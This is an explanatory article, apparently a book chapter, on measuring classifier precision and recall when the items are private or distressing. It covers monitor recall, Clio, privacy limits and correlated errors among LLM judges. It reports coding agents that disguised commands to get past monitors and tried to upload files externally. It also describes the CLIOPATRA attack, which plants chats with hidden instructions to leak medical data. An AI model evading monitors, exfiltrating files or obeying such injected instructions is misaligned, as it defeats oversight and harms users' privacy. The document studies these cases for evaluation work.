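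If the reviewer can sort the cases into blatant and subtle, she can estimate each group separately, and the two estimates add up to the correct total of 400. But the estimate for subtle cases depends on an overlap of only two messages, so one message more or fewer would change it a lot. There may also be a third kind of case that neither source ever finds, and no calculation from the overlap can reveal it.

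Dependence can also make recall look far worse than it is. If the service removes flagged messages before other users see them, people can report only what the detector missed, so the overlap between reports and flags will be close to zero.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. The monitor, OpenAI's own model GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. It covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI stated that the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour nobody had reported. It found, for example, agents that disguised commands to get past monitors and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet.

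In capture-recapture terms, the overlap equals the number of employee reports, so estimated recall is 100%. The strength of this estimate depends first on how many reports there were. By Lewis and colleagues' calculation, ten out of ten would support a recall of at least 74% with 95% confidence. Supporting a recall of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 out of 59.

The more serious problem is that employees probably notice the same blatant behaviour as the monitor. An engineer will report an agent that deletes her files, but she may never discover that an agent quietly weakened a test. An agent that hid its intentions well enough to evade the monitor would probably deceive her too. The result is therefore good evidence that the monitor catches what employees notice, which any useful monitor should do, but much weaker evidence that it catches hidden misbehaviour. The extra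 cases that the monitor found show that employees miss some misbehaviour, but the monitor could still be missing other cases.

OpenAI also reported that it had not detected any real cases of sabotage or scheming. As with the bottom band, how much this result shows depends on how likely the monitor was to detect such a case. Planted attacks would test this better than employee reports, and an OpenAI researcher has called such testing a high priority. The company also runs several monitors on each record, including older models. These provide a form of second detector, though models from one company may miss the same cases.

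### Which evidence answers which question

Samples from every band can also show whether scores are calibrated. In each band, the reviewer compares the average score with the share of messages that are suicidal. If messages in one band score 0.6 on average but only 12 of the 100 she reads are suicidal, a score of 0.6 greatly overstates the risk.

Comparing groups of people takes many more readings. Suppose 8% of the bottom band is in Spanish. The sample of 1,000 then includes about 80 of the band's 76,000 Spanish messages. If none of the 80 is suicidal, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/80 of 76,000, or again 2,850 suicidal messages. The sample therefore can't rule out that nearly all the missed cases are in Spanish. To check, the reviewer has to draw a separate Spanish sample from each band.

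The table sets out the evidence that each question needs and how far reading the highest-scored items can help.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Part a top-scored review plays |
|---|---|---|
| What is precision at the threshold? | A random sample of everything above the threshold, read blind | Measures precision at k, which is usually higher |
| What is recall? | Samples from every band, with known positives from independent sources as a further check | Confirms some of the cases found, but can't count the missed ones |
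| Are the scores calibrated? | The share of positives in each band, compared with the average score there | Checks only the highest band |
| Does the classifier work equally well for different groups? | Separate samples for each group, above and below the threshold | Can expose a group's false alarms if they rank high enough, but not its missed cases |
| Which cues has the classifier learned? | Edited items, comparisons with and without the cue, and low-scored counterexamples | Suggests cues to test, especially through false alarms |
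| Does the target fit the concept? | A written definition, and evidence from outside the item, such as interviews, missing context or later outcomes | Exposes obvious mismatches, but otherwise tests mainly face validity |

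## Who can read the items when they are private, distressing or illegal to view

Sampling every score band requires reading thousands of unflagged messages, almost all from people who aren't suicidal. Even if a team has enough time, the law or the service's own promises may forbid it.

### Private messages

Privacy law limits what a company may do with messages, even internally. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, lets companies process only as much personal data as their purpose requires. It sets stricter conditions for health data, which messages about suicide often contain.

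Companies' promises to their users also limit who can read the items. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that at Anthropic, a few authorised staff may read conversations that a system has flagged for breaking the usage policy. Some customers' contracts exclude their conversations from the analysis.

A rule like this permits a top-scored review but rules out the band sampling that would expose missed cases. The difference is sensible because, if 80 of the top 100 messages are real cases, most of the reading concerns people in danger. But a reviewer who reads at random intrudes on about 999 other people for every suicidal message she finds.

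Teams may also remove names and surrounding messages before anyone reads an item, but much can depend on that context, as it did with the father's medical photographs. Privacy limits interfere most with answering the third question, whether the target matches what people mean by the term. That takes evidence from outside the item, such as an interview or a medical record, which is usually even more private than the message.

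### Images that are illegal to possess

In Britain it is a crime to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, as the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. In the United States, the federal statute *18 USC 2258B* protects online services from most legal claims over reporting and preserving such images. It also requires them to minimise the number of employees with access to the images they report. The official text on GovInfo sets the same limit for the national clearinghouse that receives the reports. A blind review with two readers and a third to settle disagreements conflicts with that duty. This protection from legal claims doesn't cover acts unrelated to a service's legal duties, so a company would need legal advice before letting staff look at reported images again only to measure a classifier.

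Authorised staff can still judge whether a flagged image shows abuse, but they will find it harder to tell what the classifier responded to. To test a suspected cue, someone has to alter an image and score it again, or make new examples, and either could be a crime.

People who test whether AI systems can produce such images have the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its state law, but that the exemption doesn't protect testers from stricter federal laws. In Britain, Hanson (2025), a government minister, argued in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check that a fix worked. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 2026, lets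 the government create a defence for testers it authorises. But the section concerns technology that might create illegal material, so an outside researcher who wants to check a detector's highest-scored images can't count on it.

Reviewers can sometimes check images without looking at them. The factsheet describes a scan that British border officers use to compare the files on a device with a police database of known abuse images. The officer gets an alert but doesn't see the picture. An organisation with lawful access to such a database could run a classifier on it and publish only the share of images flagged. That share would estimate the classifier's recall on known images, though new ones may be harder to detect.

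### The effects on readers

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had symptoms associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored about the same as those who saw it less often.

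An earlier online survey found moderate to severe distress in over a third of moderators, but distressed people may have been more likely to answer it. The later survey had a response rate of 80%, so it is less likely to have this bias, but it can't show that the content caused the distress, and it leaves out anyone who had already quit. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes similar risks for people who deliberately get AI systems to produce harmful content and then document it.

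If daily exposure is the main problem, spreading the reading over more people would help, but privacy promises and the American statute are reasons to have as few readers as possible.

Distress most affects the first question, whether the flagged items are right, because the worst material tends to collect at the top of the list. A manager who wants to protect staff may drop the second reader or cut the sample. If a reviewer confirms 24 of 25 randomly chosen flagged messages, the Wilson interval for precision runs from about 80% to 99%, compared with 89% to 98% for 95 of 100. Moderators in an earlier study that Spence and DeMarco cite also reported becoming desensitised, which could change what they count as serious.

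Another option is to alter images before moderators see them, which Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) examine in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. But blurring a picture may remove the detail a reviewer needs to tell whether the flag was right.

### Clio: reading summaries instead of conversations

In December 2024 Anthropic published Clio, a system for studying how people use its model Claude without having staff read their conversations.

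1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups the conversations by these numbers.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
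4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and it recovered those topics with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it skips steps 3 and 5, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

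Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the groups where the two measures differed were the most informative.

Groups with high concern scores but few flags pointed to missed cases. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, although the usage policy forbids them. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Groups with many flags but low concern scores pointed to false alarms, such as questions about computer security, questions about combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and requests for help with a CV. The researchers suggest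 that the personal details in a CV resemble those in conversations about tracking people, and the classifiers could plausibly have learned to flag such details.

A review of the classifier's highest-scored items could have found the false alarms but not the translations. Clio could find both because it started from a random sample of all conversations. However, the researchers assumed the concern scores were correct. If Claude had also rated translated sexual content as harmless, that group would have had a low concern score and few flags, and nobody would have had a reason to look at it. The 31% doesn't measure recall, because a group's title may not fit every conversation in it.

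### What summaries conceal

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is poorly suited to rare cases. If Clio had used a minimum group size of 50 on the 600 Ash conversations that clinicians read, the six with suicidal or self-harm content could not have formed their own group. They would have been hidden in a larger group with a title such as "emotional support".

Summaries also remove much of the evidence about which cues a classifier has learned. If it responds to crisis-line numbers, a reviewer can't tell that from a summary such as "users describe feeling hopeless" and needs the original wording.

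Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote their own questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and Anthropic admits that such errors are "hard to catch" when no one can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on the pilot's conversations, where casual and creative use was less common.

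The pilot let outsiders ask their own questions, but they couldn't check Claude's answers against the conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links a survey of users to data on how they use Claude, through a similar privacy-preserving system. A service could in principle get evidence from outside the conversation in the same way, by asking willing users about their state of mind and comparing their answers with a classifier's scores, without anyone reading their messages.

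Summaries can also leak what they are meant to hide. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and submits many copies of a chat that mentions those details. If groups need at least 50 chats, the attacker's 49 copies form a group only when the target's chat joins them. The copies also contain hidden instructions to reveal the target's illness in the summary. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and the model that checks summaries for private information missed major leaks. An outside audit of the pilot by Imperial College London found no way to identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations.

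*Urania* (2025) presents a similar system with a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which ensures that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the output. The output therefore can't reliably reveal a rare event, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### Language models as readers

A language model can also read the items and label each one. It could read all million messages, including the most disturbing, and leave only a small sample for people to check. But it may repeat the classifier's errors, especially if the two were trained on the same data.

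*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models grade other models' answers. The graders tended to mark a wrong answer as correct if they would have given the same one, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. A company that checks its classifier with a closely related model could overstate the classifier's precision in the same way.

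Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were right on 29% of the items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. With independent errors, one would expect all nine to fail on less than one item in the whole test, but they did so on 51.

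Models from different companies still make correlated errors, so choosing across companies isn't enough to get independent judgments. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as between Google's Gemini models. On a safety dataset, six leading models were worth about two independent judges. Adding five models with openly available weights raised that to 3.1, so mixing different kinds of model does help.

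A different kind of judge can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, because the people who supplied the reference labels also disagreed with one another.

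### What a human-checked subsample can correct

A team can't find shared errors just by looking for contradictions between models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models don't contradict each other when they consistently make the same mistake. The team needs people to label a random sample that includes items the model rejected, which the second-model check in the Transluce study left out.

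Suppose a model reads all 2,000 flagged messages and accepts 1,200 as suicidal. Clinicians then read a random 200 without seeing the model's verdicts.

| Model's verdict | Flagged messages | Read by clinicians | Confirmed as suicidal | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal | 1,200 | 120 | 84 | 840 |
| Not suicidal | 800 | 80 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 90 | 900 |

The model's labels alone would give a precision of 60%, but the corrected figure is 45%. The clinicians' 200 readings alone would also have given 45%, but adding the model narrows the margin of error from about 6.9 percentage points to 5.4. Without the model, the clinicians would have had to read about 320 messages to get that margin. Reading fewer messages is useful when each one is distressing, but the reduction would be smaller if the model's labels matched the clinicians' less often.

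The correction works much less well for missed cases. Suppose the model also reads the 950,000 messages in the bottom band and marks 500 as suicidal. Clinicians should read those 500 first. That leaves 949,500 messages that both the classifier and the model rejected. If clinicians read a random 1,000 of them and find nothing, the group could still contain up to about 2,850 suicidal messages, by the rule of three. The cases that both systems miss for the same reason are all in this group, so a second automated reading can't replace the human sample.

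The subsample also corrects the model only towards the clinicians' judgement. If they misunderstand teenage slang, the corrected figure will contain their mistake.

### What to publish when nobody can see the items

A team that can't publish the messages can still give outsiders enough information to check its arithmetic and judge its method. The entry for the worked example with three score bands might look like this.

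| What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Definition | The writer states or clearly implies a present intention to die. Past attempts and worries about a friend don't count. |
| Number read in each band | 200 of 2,000 flagged messages, 600 of 48,000 in the middle band, 1,000 of 950,000 in the bottom band |
| Readers | Two clinical psychologists who did not work on the classifier. They saw five earlier messages for context, with names removed, and no scores. |
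| Agreement before discussion | The same verdict on 188 of the 200 flagged messages (kappa 0.88) |
| Example of a false alarm | "My exam is tomorrow, just bury me now" (synthetic; the classifier scored this wording 0.97) |

The team has to measure agreement before the readers discuss their verdicts, because discussion can produce agreement without making the labels more accurate. The team should also list what it left out. In its pilot, Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards, less than 5% in each study, and told the researchers which ones and why.

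Real quotations can identify people, since anyone who has seen a message may recognise it. Tamkin and colleagues avoided this by using made-up Dungeons & Dragons statistics, which they labelled "illustrative, not real". A paraphrase needs a label too, and the team should run it through the classifier before publishing it. If the original scored 0.97 and the paraphrase scores 0.40, the rewording probably removed the cue the example was meant to show.

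Even a synthetic example of an abuse image would be illegal. The team can describe the kinds of false alarm in words, but only another organisation with lawful access to the images can repeat the review.
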